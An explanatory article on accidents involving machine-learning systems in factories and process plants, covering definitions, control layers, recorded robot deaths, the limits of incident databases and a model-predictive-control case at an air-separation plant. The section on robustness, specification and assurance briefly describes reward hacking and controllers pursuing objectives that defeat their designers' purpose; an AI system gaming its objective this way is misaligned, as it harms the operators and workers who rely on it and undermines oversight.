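# Accidents of machine-learning systems in industrial settings

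## What is a machine-learning accident in industry?

A machine-learning accident in industry is unintended harm from a machine-learning system operating in a factory, process plant, warehouse or mine. A machine-learning system has a learned component, meaning at least one function that affects the output and that engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. The harm can be to people, equipment, production or the environment. It results from a fault in the system's objective (the quantity its designers train or set it to maximise or minimise), training, code or installation. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not.

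Much industrial automation has no learned component. For example, a conveyor that stops when someone steps through a light curtain follows a rule that an engineer wrote. The term "artificial intelligence" can cover both rule-based and machine-learning systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, counts ladder logic (the simple switching rules that factory controllers run) and some safety shutdown systems as AI without machine learning. A reader who learns only that "an AI system" injured a worker therefore knows little about what went wrong.

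### The definition and its borders

Most of the later argument relies on the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real-world AI system badly. It names three causes: specifying the wrong objective, taking too little care over the learning process, and making other implementation errors related to machine learning. It later describes an accident more loosely, as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system built and deployed for it produced "harmful and unexpected results". The difference in wording matters because people can expect a harmful result without intending it.

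They then sort accidents by where the design process failed. If the formal objective is wrong, more data and better training will not help. For example, a furnace controller that minimises fuel use, with no term for wear on the lining, will wear out the lining however well it learns. Sometimes the designer knows the right objective but can evaluate it only rarely, as when the only true test of a casting is to cut it open. In other cases the objective is right, but there is too little data or the model is too crude to achieve it.

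The definition excludes misuse, in which a person uses a working system to do harm, and attacks, in which someone deliberately corrupts the data, the software or the inputs. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, draws the same line, but its examples show that the same technical weakness can cause accidents and also be exploited in attacks. Researchers made vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs, as an attacker would. In one of the brief's invented scenarios, an engineer at a grid operator accidentally releases simulated data into a live feed, and a utility's machine-learning dispatch software shuts down several power plants. In both cases, the models fail on inputs that their builders had not prepared them for, and only the intentions of the people involved differ.

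The boundary between machine-learning accidents and ordinary mechanical failures is less clear. A workable test is whether a learned component's output, and not just its presence on the machine, contributed to the harm. A burst hydraulic hose is a mechanical failure even on a machine that uses many neural networks. A broken sensor is also a mechanical failure, but it can lead to a machine-learning accident if a learned controller treats the sensor's flat signal as normal and acts on it.

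### How engineers fit a model to data

A model in this sense is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Suppose an engineer wants to predict the temperature of a pump bearing an hour ahead from the pump's speed, its load and the air temperature. She gathers past records in which the later temperature is known. The training program starts with arbitrary parameters, compares the formula's predictions with the records, nudges the parameters in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Written out, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

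L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ))²

where xᵢ stands for the conditions in record i, yᵢ for the temperature that followed, f for the formula and N for the number of records.

That line already shows much of what can go wrong. The sum runs only over cases in the records, but the finished formula returns a number for any input, including conditions that no record covers. Engineers call the gap between training conditions and working conditions distribution shift. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose behavior, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. The squared error is also the same whether a prediction is five degrees too low or five degrees too high, although only the low one hides a bearing that is about to fail. And the parameters capture whatever regularities the records contain, whether or not those reflect the physics. *Generative Model Predictive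 Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a review of learned models in manufacturing control, identifies this reliance on statistical association as an obstacle to linking predictions to the mechanisms of the process.

The output serves different purposes in different systems. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as sound and defective welds. Usually it computes a score and someone chooses the cut-off, so a plant can miss fewer defects by scrapping more good parts, but it can seldom eliminate both errors. A predictor returns a quantity, such as the number of days before a gearbox fails. This is often difficult because gearboxes rarely fail, which leaves few examples to fit.

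A model that acts outputs a command for the machine, such as a valve position, a steering angle, or a new set-point (the target value a controller is set to maintain). Designers often train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and is adjusted to favour those that earn more reward. Trying random actions on a live distillation column would be reckless, so designers usually run the trials in a simulator, and the model inherits the simulator's errors.

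A model that only makes predictions can still affect how a plant runs. In model predictive control, a controller repeatedly uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of possible sequences of actions, then carries out the first part of the best one. The review of manufacturing control found that learned models are used there mainly to represent plant behaviour too nonlinear for simple equations, and also to estimate quality variables that are hard to measure directly. An error in such a model's prediction can therefore lead the controller to set a valve to the wrong position.

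### The layers of a plant

The lowest layer of an industrial plant's control system consists of sensors, which measure, and actuators, which move things. Controllers sit above them. A basic controller runs a feedback loop. For example, it measures the level in a tank, compares it with the set-point, adjusts a valve slightly, and measures again. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes further layers in a modern chemical plant, where model predictive control coordinates these loops and real-time optimisation above it steers the plant towards an economic goal. All these layers rely on the plant staying inside its design envelope, the range of conditions its engineers planned for.

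Outside the envelope, the only automatic responses are alarms and, as a last resort, a shutdown. Human operators have to notice the departure, work out its cause from measurements that may contradict one another, and decide whether to correct it or shut the plant down. If they fail, a safety-instrumented system shuts the process down automatically, which is called tripping the plant. This automatic shutdown is a safety function, meant to bring the plant to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or acceptably small, or to keep it there. Designers normally give the safety-instrumented system its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the ordinary controls does not disable it too.

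CISA and its partners use the Purdue Model, a common scheme of numbered levels, to show where AI might be added to industrial systems. Their examples include both established and potential uses.

| Level | What sits there | Learned components that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | None as such; the devices supply training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to keep a known safe state |
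| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Maintenance prediction; recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and software agents for workflow; analysis of plant and office data |

### Where learned components work today

The OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, which draws on interviews with European firms and business associations up to April 2025, lists quality control and predictive maintenance among the mature applications of AI. Cameras check weld seams, castings and circuit boards, and models monitor motors and gearboxes for signs of failure. But the OECD calls uptake in manufacturing "modest and highly fragmented", with pharmaceuticals and electronics ahead of food, textiles and basic metals. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses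 with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, as reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. That figure gives little guidance on industrial use, because the most common use was analysing written language, which doesn't involve operating machinery.

Learned control of a running process is rarer and newer. In October 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Its engineers trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to keep the plant's safety functions. Yokogawa, the vendor, claims initial savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power, but a detailed evaluation was still under way when it published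 these figures. The announcement is still good evidence of the kind of control used, since Yokogawa names the algorithm and states that it acts on the process.

Language models have so far been used at this layer mainly in research. Alhazmi placed one, Claude Sonnet-5, above the basic loops of a simulated chemical plant. The model could change set-points within fixed limits, start protective routines prepared in advance or order a shutdown, but it could not move an actuator directly, and a checking program tested every proposal. The plant stayed within its hard limits in all 39 test runs, compared with 24 under the basic loops alone. A simple scripted table of rules, given the same information and the same checker, also kept the plant within those limits every time, although it identified the cause of the disturbance far less often. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the whole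 arrangement than for the language model. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

In robotics, the learned part is most often perception. Process Online's *IFR releases position paper on AI in robotics* (2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics describes deep-learning vision that lets robots recognise objects, read barcodes and sort goods. Wiley Industry News' *AI in robotics* (2026), covering the same position paper, reports that warehousing leads in combining AI with robots, followed by manufacturing. The OECD also lists systems that detect a person near heavy machinery and disable the machine. The learned component in such a system performs a safety function, and whether it can do so reliably enough is a separate and harder question.

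Mobile machines are the hardest to classify. *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (Power Progress, 2026) reports that Komatsu has commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless haul truck, a model that carries 290 metric tons. The Chinese manufacturer CiDi claims to have shipped more than 1,900 autonomous mining trucks (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). "Autonomous" here means that nobody is driving. Komatsu first sold its system in 2008, and it does not identify any of the truck's functions as learned in its announcement. A collision involving such a truck counts as a machine-learning accident only if further evidence shows that a learned component played a part.

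### The same error on a screen and on a valve

Whether a model's error causes an accident can depend on whether its output controls equipment directly. For example, if a dryer's moisture sensor drifts so that the product seems wetter than it is, a learned model might recommend raising the burner set-point from 180 to 230 degrees. If the recommendation appears on a display, an operator who has just seen a dry laboratory sample can ignore it without harm. If the model writes the same set-point to the controller, the burner heats up and the product scorches or catches fire. Likewise, a vision system that places the edge of a pallet twenty centimetres too far to the left may only draw a crooked box on a monitor, but if the system guides a robot, the same error can swing the gripper through the place where someone is standing.

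Amodei and colleagues contrast systems that only make recommendations, whose capacity for harm is relatively limited, with machines that control industrial processes, which can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. CISA and its partners add that problems with active systems can escalate before operators become aware of them, and advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop.

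Feedback makes the difference even larger. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) reports a trial of a predictive controller in "advisor mode", in which the controller calculated actions but did not apply them. Past control of the outgoing product's moisture had been poor. The median process capability index, which measures how well output stays within specification, was well below 1, and the usual benchmark is 1.33. The controller's calculations suggested a large improvement, but the trial produced no data on the process under its control, so the usual measures of accumulated control error did not apply. An advisory trial is safe because the controller does not act on the plant, but for the same reason it cannot show how the plant would respond once each action begins to alter the next measurement.

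Advice is harmless only while there is a safeguard between it and the plant. A fault predictor that controls no equipment can still fail to warn of a bearing failure, or stop production unnecessarily through a run of false alarms. Checking a system's actions also does not check the reasoning behind them. In one of Alhazmi's simulated runs, the same language model at a lower reasoning setting blamed a sticking valve for a disturbance in the feed composition. Every action it took passed the checker, but the plant still tripped. The safety function worked, but production was lost. The plant would also have tripped under the basic loops in that scenario, so the model failed to prevent the loss but cannot be said to have caused it.

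### Robustness, specification and assurance

Arnold and Toner sort failures into three classes, using a framework they credit to DeepMind's safety team. Their scenarios are fictional, though they say most are based on real incidents.

A failure of robustness occurs when abnormal or unexpected inputs cause a system to malfunction. In a hypothetical example from the brief, a chemical company trains a model on millions of hours of operating data to identify when it is safe to open the exhaust vents. The model proves reliable and the staff come to trust it. Then a windstorm disrupts several sensors, the output stays at "safe", and the operators leave the vents open. An unscheduled production run releases chlorine gas, which drifts towards the city.

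A failure of specification occurs when a system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted. In the brief's example, a utility's dispatch software is very good at shifting output between power stations to profit from price swings during a heat wave. But its algorithm does not account for wear, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines fail. Reward hacking, where a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose, is also a failure of specification.

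Assurance fails when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Arnold and Toner illustrate this with a tanker, an ambulance service and an airliner. An industrial counterpart would be a cement kiln in which a learned optimiser adjusts forty set-points every few seconds. The operator can see the values change but not why, and cannot take manual control of one loop without switching off the whole optimiser, so he leaves it running until the kiln overheats. Testing beforehand offers limited protection because such a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and checking a sample of its decisions gives little confidence about extreme cases, even if it gives confidence about the average one.

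These classes sort failures, and a single accident can involve several. The chlorine release began with bad sensor data, but it would not have happened if operators had still questioned the output. Specification and robustness match two of the sources of error in Amodei and colleagues' scheme quite closely, the wrong objective and the shift away from training conditions. Assurance matches only partly. Their concern with oversight is how to judge behaviour against an objective that takes a lot of effort to evaluate, whereas assurance also covers whether an operator can see what a running system is doing and stop it. An installer's mistake, such as swapping two sensor cables, fits none of the three classes neatly. The model would receive strange inputs and look fragile, although the fault was in the wiring.

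### Whose intention counts?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper by Raji and Dobbe (2024), compares the 2016 scheme with real events and raises an objection relevant to cases like the swapped cables. They argue that a vocabulary based on departures from the designer's intent focuses on what the developer controls, such as the reward and the training conditions, and misses organisations, deployment and the people the system affects.

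Raji and Dobbe draw their main evidence from road accidents. In March 2018 a test car running Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a truck near Williston, Florida, in a fatal crash. Raji and Dobbe describe both companies as developing their models with data from cars on public roads. Press coverage focused on what the software had failed to recognise, while the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an inadequate safety culture at Uber, where managers could review how test drivers behaved but "rarely did so". In the Tesla case, the board named overreliance on automation among the key causes and found that monitoring the driver's hands on the wheel did not keep him engaged. Raji and Dobbe observe that both products were in effect undergoing public tests and that everyone expected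 them to fail sometimes, yet there was no adequate protection for when they did.

The definition already covers some of the cases this objection raises. Amodei and colleagues include implementation errors and write of systems "designed and deployed", so a mis-wired sensor or a botched software update fits. The death in Tempe also fits, because it was plainly unintended and harmful. A definition has to identify the event but need not list every cause, so an accident caused by a poor safety culture can still count. The criticism is stronger against the 2016 scheme for sorting causes, which covers only the technical process, than against the definition.

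The definition cannot accommodate other parts of Raji and Dobbe's critique. If engineers expect a system under test to fail, its failure is not "unexpected", so the looser of the two wordings would exclude the cases that Raji and Dobbe discuss. "Unintended" still applies, since nobody at Uber meant to kill a pedestrian. Raji and Dobbe also object to the assumption that designers are benevolent, and point out that those who control a system may knowingly set its priorities against other people's interests. If a warehouse owner sets scheduling software to a pace that the owner knows will injure pickers, the software is working as intended. Calling those injuries accidents would understate the owner's responsibility for them, but if they are excluded, a count of accidents will miss some of the harm that learned systems do at work.

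Industrial systems rarely have a single designer, unlike the office-cleaning robot in the 2016 paper. A vendor trains the model, an integrator connects it to the controls, and the plant's owner decides what it may move and later changes the raw material. Each of them can act as intended while the combination does harm. A better definition would keep the word "unintended", because intent distinguishes accidents from misuse and attacks, but apply it to everyone who specifies, trains, installs or runs the system. An inquiry then has to establish what the learned component output, who connected that output to the machinery, and what each party assumed was someone else's job to check.

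## Which recorded industrial accidents involved machine learning?

In November 2023 an industrial robot killed a man at a plant in Goseong, South Korea, that packs bell peppers and other vegetables for export. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check that this one worked properly. Its arm pressed him against a conveyor belt and crushed his head and chest. The police at first believed that the sensor had recognised him as a box and that the gripper had then lifted him, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*.

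Two days after the death, the police gave a different account. Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local police station, denied that it was an advanced AI robot and called it "a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets", Kim reported for the Associated Press in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. Another officer, who would not give his name, said that the robot's sensors were meant to detect boxes. He said security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," he said. The police were still checking the machine for defects when CBS News published *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), and they do not appear to have published an outcome.

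These statements show that a sensor was meant to detect boxes and that its signal could start the arm, but not how the sensor worked. It could have been a light beam at a fixed height or a camera with a trained classifier. Kang's description makes the camera less likely, but he was a police officer speaking within days of the death, not an engineer who had examined the controller. Even a machine that isn't considered advanced can contain a small trained classifier.

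If the officer was right about the video, though, the type of sensor hardly matters, since even a perfect box detector would have found the box in the man's hands. He died because the arm could still move under power while he was within its reach.

### How cases enter the databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms from AI. Its entry on the Goseong accident, *Stacking robot fatally crushes employee in South Korea*, is based on the first police account and cites two British newspaper reports. One of them, as copied in the database, cites the Yonhap news agency for a police statement that the robot seemed to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. The entry's description mentions neither Kang's denial nor the video. It also includes standard wording alleging that an unknown party "developed an AI system", because the form has a field for the AI's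 developer but no way to record that there may have been no AI.

A program then added labels from a risk taxonomy developed at MIT, and the entry marks them "Machine-Classified". The labels name "AI" as the responsible entity and lack of capability or robustness as the type of risk. The first label records which entity "is presented as the main cause", according to the definition beside it. It therefore reflects how two newspapers described the accident, but someone who filters the database for deaths caused by AI could easily mistake it for a finding about the cause.

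People submit cases to this database with supporting sources, mostly news reports, and editors review them (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead automatically collects news reports, groups those about the same event, and generates a summary and a classification. It calls an event an incident if harm occurred and a hazard if harm was only plausible. Each page carries a warning not to take its contents as the OECD's official views.

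The automatic method produces far more entries. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the two collections with a third, the curated AIAAIC repository, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of them. Before counting, they screened every report from the monitor for whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed. But they used language models to code the incidents from the records and the articles cited there, so the coding cannot include facts about a controller that the journalist never learned.

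The companies that know whether a machine used machine learning seldom add to these records. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 of the incidents with US securities filings by the companies involved, and found that those companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. They also note that under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public.

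### Volkswagen, Tesla and Amazon

In June 2015, a robot at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, gripped a contractor who was helping to install it and crushed him against a metal plate, killing him. He was 21 or 22. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Robot kills worker at German Volkswagen plant*, draws on 27 reports. A human-written annotation under the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's taxonomy reads "no AI linked to the robot" and adds that Volkswagen attributed the death to human error, but the machine-generated labels on the same page list AI as the cause.

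The page gives conflicting dates for the accident. The headline date is 15 July 2014, the annotation gives 29 June 2015, and an older classification has the incident ending on 24 June 2015, before the man died. Most of the reports put the accident on a Monday, which fits 29 June. A researcher who sorts the database by year would therefore place the death in 2014 instead of 2015.

The annotation is the best evidence on the robot's control system, and it records no machine learning. It relies on press reports, and the main source for what went wrong was Volkswagen, which had an interest in not blaming its robot or its safety procedures. German prosecutors opened an investigation, but the entry gives no result. Nobody quoted in the entry identifies the controller or explains why the robot started while the man was inside its cage.

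In November 2021, a robot that moved aluminium car parts at Tesla's factory near Austin, Texas, pinned an engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm until workers pressed the emergency stop. The AI Incident Database entry *A Robot at a Tesla Factory in Texas Allegedly Injured an Engineer* contains five press reports from two years later, which rely on witnesses and an injury report filed with regulators. Those sources are decent evidence that the injury happened, but nothing in the entry describes how the robot was controlled.

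Without that information, the OECD monitor's software guessed that the robot used AI. Its explanation for the label, in the OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury*, first describes the robot as "likely AI-enabled or automated". Two sentences later, it refers to the robot as "the AI system" and attributes the injury directly to its malfunction or use. The first description would fit nearly every robot in a car factory, because it includes any robot that is automated. According to the summary on the same page, someone had mistakenly left the robot active during maintenance. If so, it may have been carrying out its ordinary programmed movement.

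In December 2018, an automated machine punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, and 24 workers went to hospital, according to press reports at the time. The description "automated machine" doesn't establish whether machine learning was involved, because a gripper with a fixed closing force can puncture an aerosol can as readily as one that has learned how hard to squeeze.

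### Humanoid robots

The labelling also goes wrong with humanoid robots, because they look intelligent. Surveillance footage from a Chinese factory in 2025 showed a humanoid hanging from a crane and thrashing its arms while workers backed away. The OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* includes a generated explanation that the robot's unexpected aggressive behaviour "implies the involvement of an AI system". The inference is weak, and the entry doesn't name the manufacturer or the controller. A robot on a strap can thrash because its balance controller keeps correcting for a fall that the strap prevents, and engineers can write such a controller by hand or train it.

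The case of the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, is better documented but harder to classify. In a video that spread in December 2025, a G1 copying a man's movements kicked him, and he doubled over in pain. This happened during a test, not factory work, so the case is useful here mainly as a check on how accidents are labelled. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* gathers 21 articles. It classifies one as a report of a hazard because nobody had reported an injury, and 16 as reports of an incident. The other four are not about the kick.

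The explanations also differ on what went wrong. One attributes the accident to an error in judging distance, another to a technical delay that mistimed the movement. Several describe a robot that learns in real time, while others describe teleoperation, in which a person's captured movements drive the machine. If the injured man was the operator, according to one headline, the robot may have copied his own kick accurately but late. Makers of humanoid robots often use reinforcement learning to train the software that turns captured movements into motor commands while keeping the robot upright, so a learned component may well have been running. The monitor's entry does not establish that one was, or that its output was wrong.

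### What the injury statistics count

Official injury records avoid the bias towards newsworthy accidents, but they were designed for other purposes. For *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders and colleagues searched the reports that US employers must file after a worker's amputation, loss of an eye or admission to hospital, and identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them and caused 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 and caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The researchers also coded the text of each report for the task, mechanism and contributing factors, and concluded that the reports needed more structure and detail.

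*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), a study for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), found 41 deaths in those 26 years. The federal census of fatal injuries has no specific code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. Clerks had already removed brand names from the descriptions, so researchers can't use them to look up what a machine's controller contained.

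Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots. In 32 the robot struck or caught the victim while moving under its own power, and in 24 someone was doing maintenance on it. When the description specified the maintenance, it was mostly clearing jams, cleaning sensors or troubleshooting. The share of descriptions that mentioned maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, so fuller reporting may explain part of the rise.

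Neither study separates robots with learned components from the rest. Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, and the pattern is older than machine learning in factories. In the first robot death that NIOSH investigated, in 1984, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the arm struck him. In another case, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again. The deaths at Goseong and Baunatal closely resemble these, which is a reason to check whether a lockout was missing before considering whether a model was at fault.

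The raw records add little. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Accident Search Results* can be filtered by the keyword "Robot", though one of the matches is a death from natural causes. The list shows the date, the industry, a short description and whether anyone died, but has no column for the type of control.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues looked for workplace incidents among all 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to November 2025. They had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, decide which had happened at work, and it picked 286, or nearly 23%. They had checked the method on 100 incidents that two researchers had also classified. Agreement with the researchers, measured by Cohen's kappa (which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.66 at first and 0.85 after they revised the instructions. They used the same 100 incidents to revise the instructions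 and to measure the improvement, so the second figure probably overstates the agreement a little.

The figure of 286 does not show how many of the incidents happened in factories, and it includes every doubtful entry in the database. To find out what kind of AI had failed, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues matched the incidents to a list of 171 occupational tasks. They had restricted the list to tasks done on a computer, such as drafting a report, which excluded physical work such as clearing a jam in a robot cell. Only 214 incidents matched. Their main result, that 83% of workplace incidents stem from a mismatch between what workers wanted from the AI and what they got, therefore applies to lawyers, recruiters and other people who work at computers.

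### What a record has to establish

Under the definition of a machine-learning accident, a case counts only if we can answer three questions from the record. The first is whether the system had a learned component, meaning any relevant part that was fitted to data. A design document, an engineer's examination of the controller, or a supplier's statement as specific as Yokogawa's about the Fadhili gas plant can settle this.

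Investigators must next determine whether the learned component's output contributed to the harm. For this they need a log of what the model produced in the seconds or hours before the event, and a wiring diagram or program listing that shows what acted on that output. A palletising robot, for example, may use a camera and a trained model to find boxes, and a hand-written program to move its arm. If the program restarts the arm after a power cut and the arm hits someone, the model's output did not contribute to the injury.

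The harm must also result from a fault, and an output can contribute to an accident without being faulty. The third question is therefore whether a correct output would have prevented the harm. At Goseong it probably would not have, even if the box detector used machine learning. A correct output here is one that meets the needs of the people running the plant, whether or not the training objective rewards it. If the training objective defined correctness, a furnace controller that wears out the furnace lining to save fuel would not count as faulty.

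A case can pass all three questions and still have other causes. Suppose a machine-learning vision system mistakes a worker's sleeve for cardboard and a robot arm grabs him. The accident counts as a machine-learning accident because a correct output would have prevented it, but a locked gate would have prevented it too, so the missing lock is just as much a cause. The third question is unhelpful only when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, as in Alhazmi's simulated run, where the plant would have tripped with or without the language model. An investigator should record such a case separately instead of answering yes or no.

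| Case | Was a relevant component learned? | Did its output contribute? | Would a correct output have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goseong, 2023 | Unlikely, on the word of the police | A sensor signal probably did | Probably not, if the man was holding a box |
| Volkswagen, 2015 | No, according to the database's human annotation | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Tesla, 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; someone may have left the robot on |
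| Amazon, 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Humanoid on a crane, 2025 | Unknown; the monitor inferred it from the movements | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unitree G1, 2025 | Plausible but not established | Unknown | Unclear; the robot may have copied a real kick |

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

For more recent robot accidents, too, the answer to the first question tends to be no. In September 2026 a second man died after an accident with a palletising machine in Goseong, this time at a food factory affiliated with Ottogi. During a test, workers stopped the machine to deal with a problem. According to the company's account in *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사* (이, 2026), staff moved the workers out and restarted the machine without noticing that the man was still inside, straightening products on a pallet. Seoul Shinmun's *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져* (2026) reported signs that a colleague had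 come out first and believed the man had followed. The police and the labour ministry are still investigating. Whatever software found the products, someone seems to have restarted the machine because they mistakenly believed the cell was empty.

Official accounts from other countries are similar. In Queensland, Australia, a robotic arm reactivated in January 2025 and knocked over a worker, breaking three ribs. The court summary from the Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor cites a lack of isolation, which means cutting off a machine's energy before anyone goes near it. *Kildare company fined €75,000 after worker was struck and killed* (2025), from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, describes a man who reached a robotic arm through a gate the company had added later, which bypassed the built-in protections. *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, from Japan's Shizuoka Labour Bureau, covers an agency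 worker on a welding line who leaned in to check the equipment in June 2025. A transfer robot trapped him against a welding jig, and he died the following January. The record gives the cause as "industrial robot" and does not describe how the robot was controlled.

Courts and regulators have little reason to investigate further. A prosecutor can prove that an employer failed to isolate a machine without knowing how its controller chose the next movement, so even an investigation that leads to a conviction may not establish whether the controller used machine learning. The published evidence does not show that machine learning was involved in any of these accidents, though accidents involving it may still have happened. In all of these cases, a moving machine hurt someone. If a learned model spoiled a batch or wore out a compressor, the evidence would be in maintenance logs and insurance files,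 which companies rarely publish.

### Why there is no accident rate

An accident rate divides the number of accidents by some measure of exposure, such as hours of operation. For machine learning in industry both numbers are missing. Suppose A is the true number of machine-learning accidents in a year and B the number of accidents with conventional automation. If a database records a share s of the first group and mislabels a share f of the second as AI, the number of entries it will show is

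C = sA + fB

Only the number of database entries is known. Twenty entries could come from 200 real machine-learning accidents, if one in ten reached the news and no conventional accidents were mislabelled. They could also come from 2,000 conventional accidents, if one in a hundred was wrongly attributed to machine learning and there were no real machine-learning accidents. The count therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of real machine-learning accidents. The cases above suggest that some conventional accidents are mislabelled, and the companies' near silence suggests that only a small share of machine-learning accidents reach the news, but nobody has measured either rate. A larger database does not help unless someone checks a sample of its entries against the machines themselves.

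Exposure is no easier to measure. Kim cites an International Federation of Robotics figure of 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in South Korea in 2021, the highest density in the world. That figure would serve as a rough denominator for robot injuries in general, but it doesn't distinguish a welding arm that repeats one path from an arm guided by a trained vision system. It also leaves out process plants, where a learned controller may run without any robot. Calculating a usable rate would require a register of which machines contain learned components and how many hours those components are in control, together with accident reports that include answers to the three questions.

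## How is such an accident analysed?

None of the robot accidents has a record of what a controller did before the harm. An accident at a plant in Nanjing, China, that separates air into its component gases for a steelworks is better documented. An automatic controller there acted on a reading that was slightly too low, and the plant took six hours to recover. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2023) describe the accident in about a page of *Shadow operator*, to explain why they built a new system for training operators. They report lost production and no injuries. Nobody seems to have published a separate investigation, but the paper gives the type of controller, the alarm limits and the incorrect reading.

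### What the plant does

The plant can produce 20,000 cubic metres of oxygen gas an hour. It compresses and cleans air, cools it to between −170 and −190 °C, and distils it. Nitrogen boils at the lowest temperature and collects at the top of the distillation column, while oxygen collects at the bottom. Argon gathers in a narrow band in between. A side stream from that band feeds further columns, which separate the argon from the oxygen.

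The side stream must contain very little nitrogen, as Al-Chalabi (1989) explains in *Process and apparatus for controlling argon column feedstreams*, a patent application by the gas company BOC. Vapour rising through the argon column has to condense at the top and run back down as liquid. Nitrogen accumulates there with the argon and makes the condenser less effective, so less vapour flows up the column. Eventually the flow is too weak to hold the liquid on the column's trays. The liquid drains to the bottom and argon production is lost, in serious cases for about a day. Yang and colleagues call this failure a nitrogen blockage.

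The amount of nitrogen in the side stream depends partly on how fast the plant withdraws oxygen. Faster withdrawal moves the argon band down the column, which raises both argon and nitrogen in the stream. According to Al-Chalabi, a small change in the plant can raise nitrogen from tens of parts per million to thousands, while argon changes by a comparatively small percentage. A small error in an argon reading can therefore hide a large change in nitrogen.

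The plant has to adjust its oxygen output as the steelworks' demand changes. An increase from 19,000 to 20,000 cubic metres an hour must be complete within 20 minutes, with the oxygen still more than 99.6% pure. An operator doing this by hand typically makes 80 to 100 adjustments. The plant therefore used an automatic controller, which the operators supervised.

### What the controller was optimising

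The controller was not a neural network. It used model predictive control, which chooses adjustments by predicting their effects. Yang and colleagues publish the design of a controller of this type. Its upper layer selects a new steady operating point whenever demand changes. It gives priority to requirements such as product purity, and then minimises the electricity used to compress air. The lower layer moves the plant to that point by recalculating ten valve positions and set-points every half minute. Leaving out the weights on each term, it minimises

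J = Σ‖r − ŷ‖² + Σ‖ε‖² + Σ‖Δu‖² + Σ‖u − u*‖²

where ŷ stands for the predicted measurements, r for the path they should follow, ε for the amount by which a prediction exceeds a limit, Δu for the size of each adjustment, u for the valve positions and set-points, and u* for the values that the upper layer has chosen for them. The controller therefore balances staying on the path against breaking limits and making abrupt changes.

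The predictions come from a model whose parameters the researchers fitted to recorded inputs and outputs, a process control engineers call identification. They fitted a linear model at each of four oxygen loads and blended the four according to the current load. The blended model is a learned component, although far simpler than a neural network.

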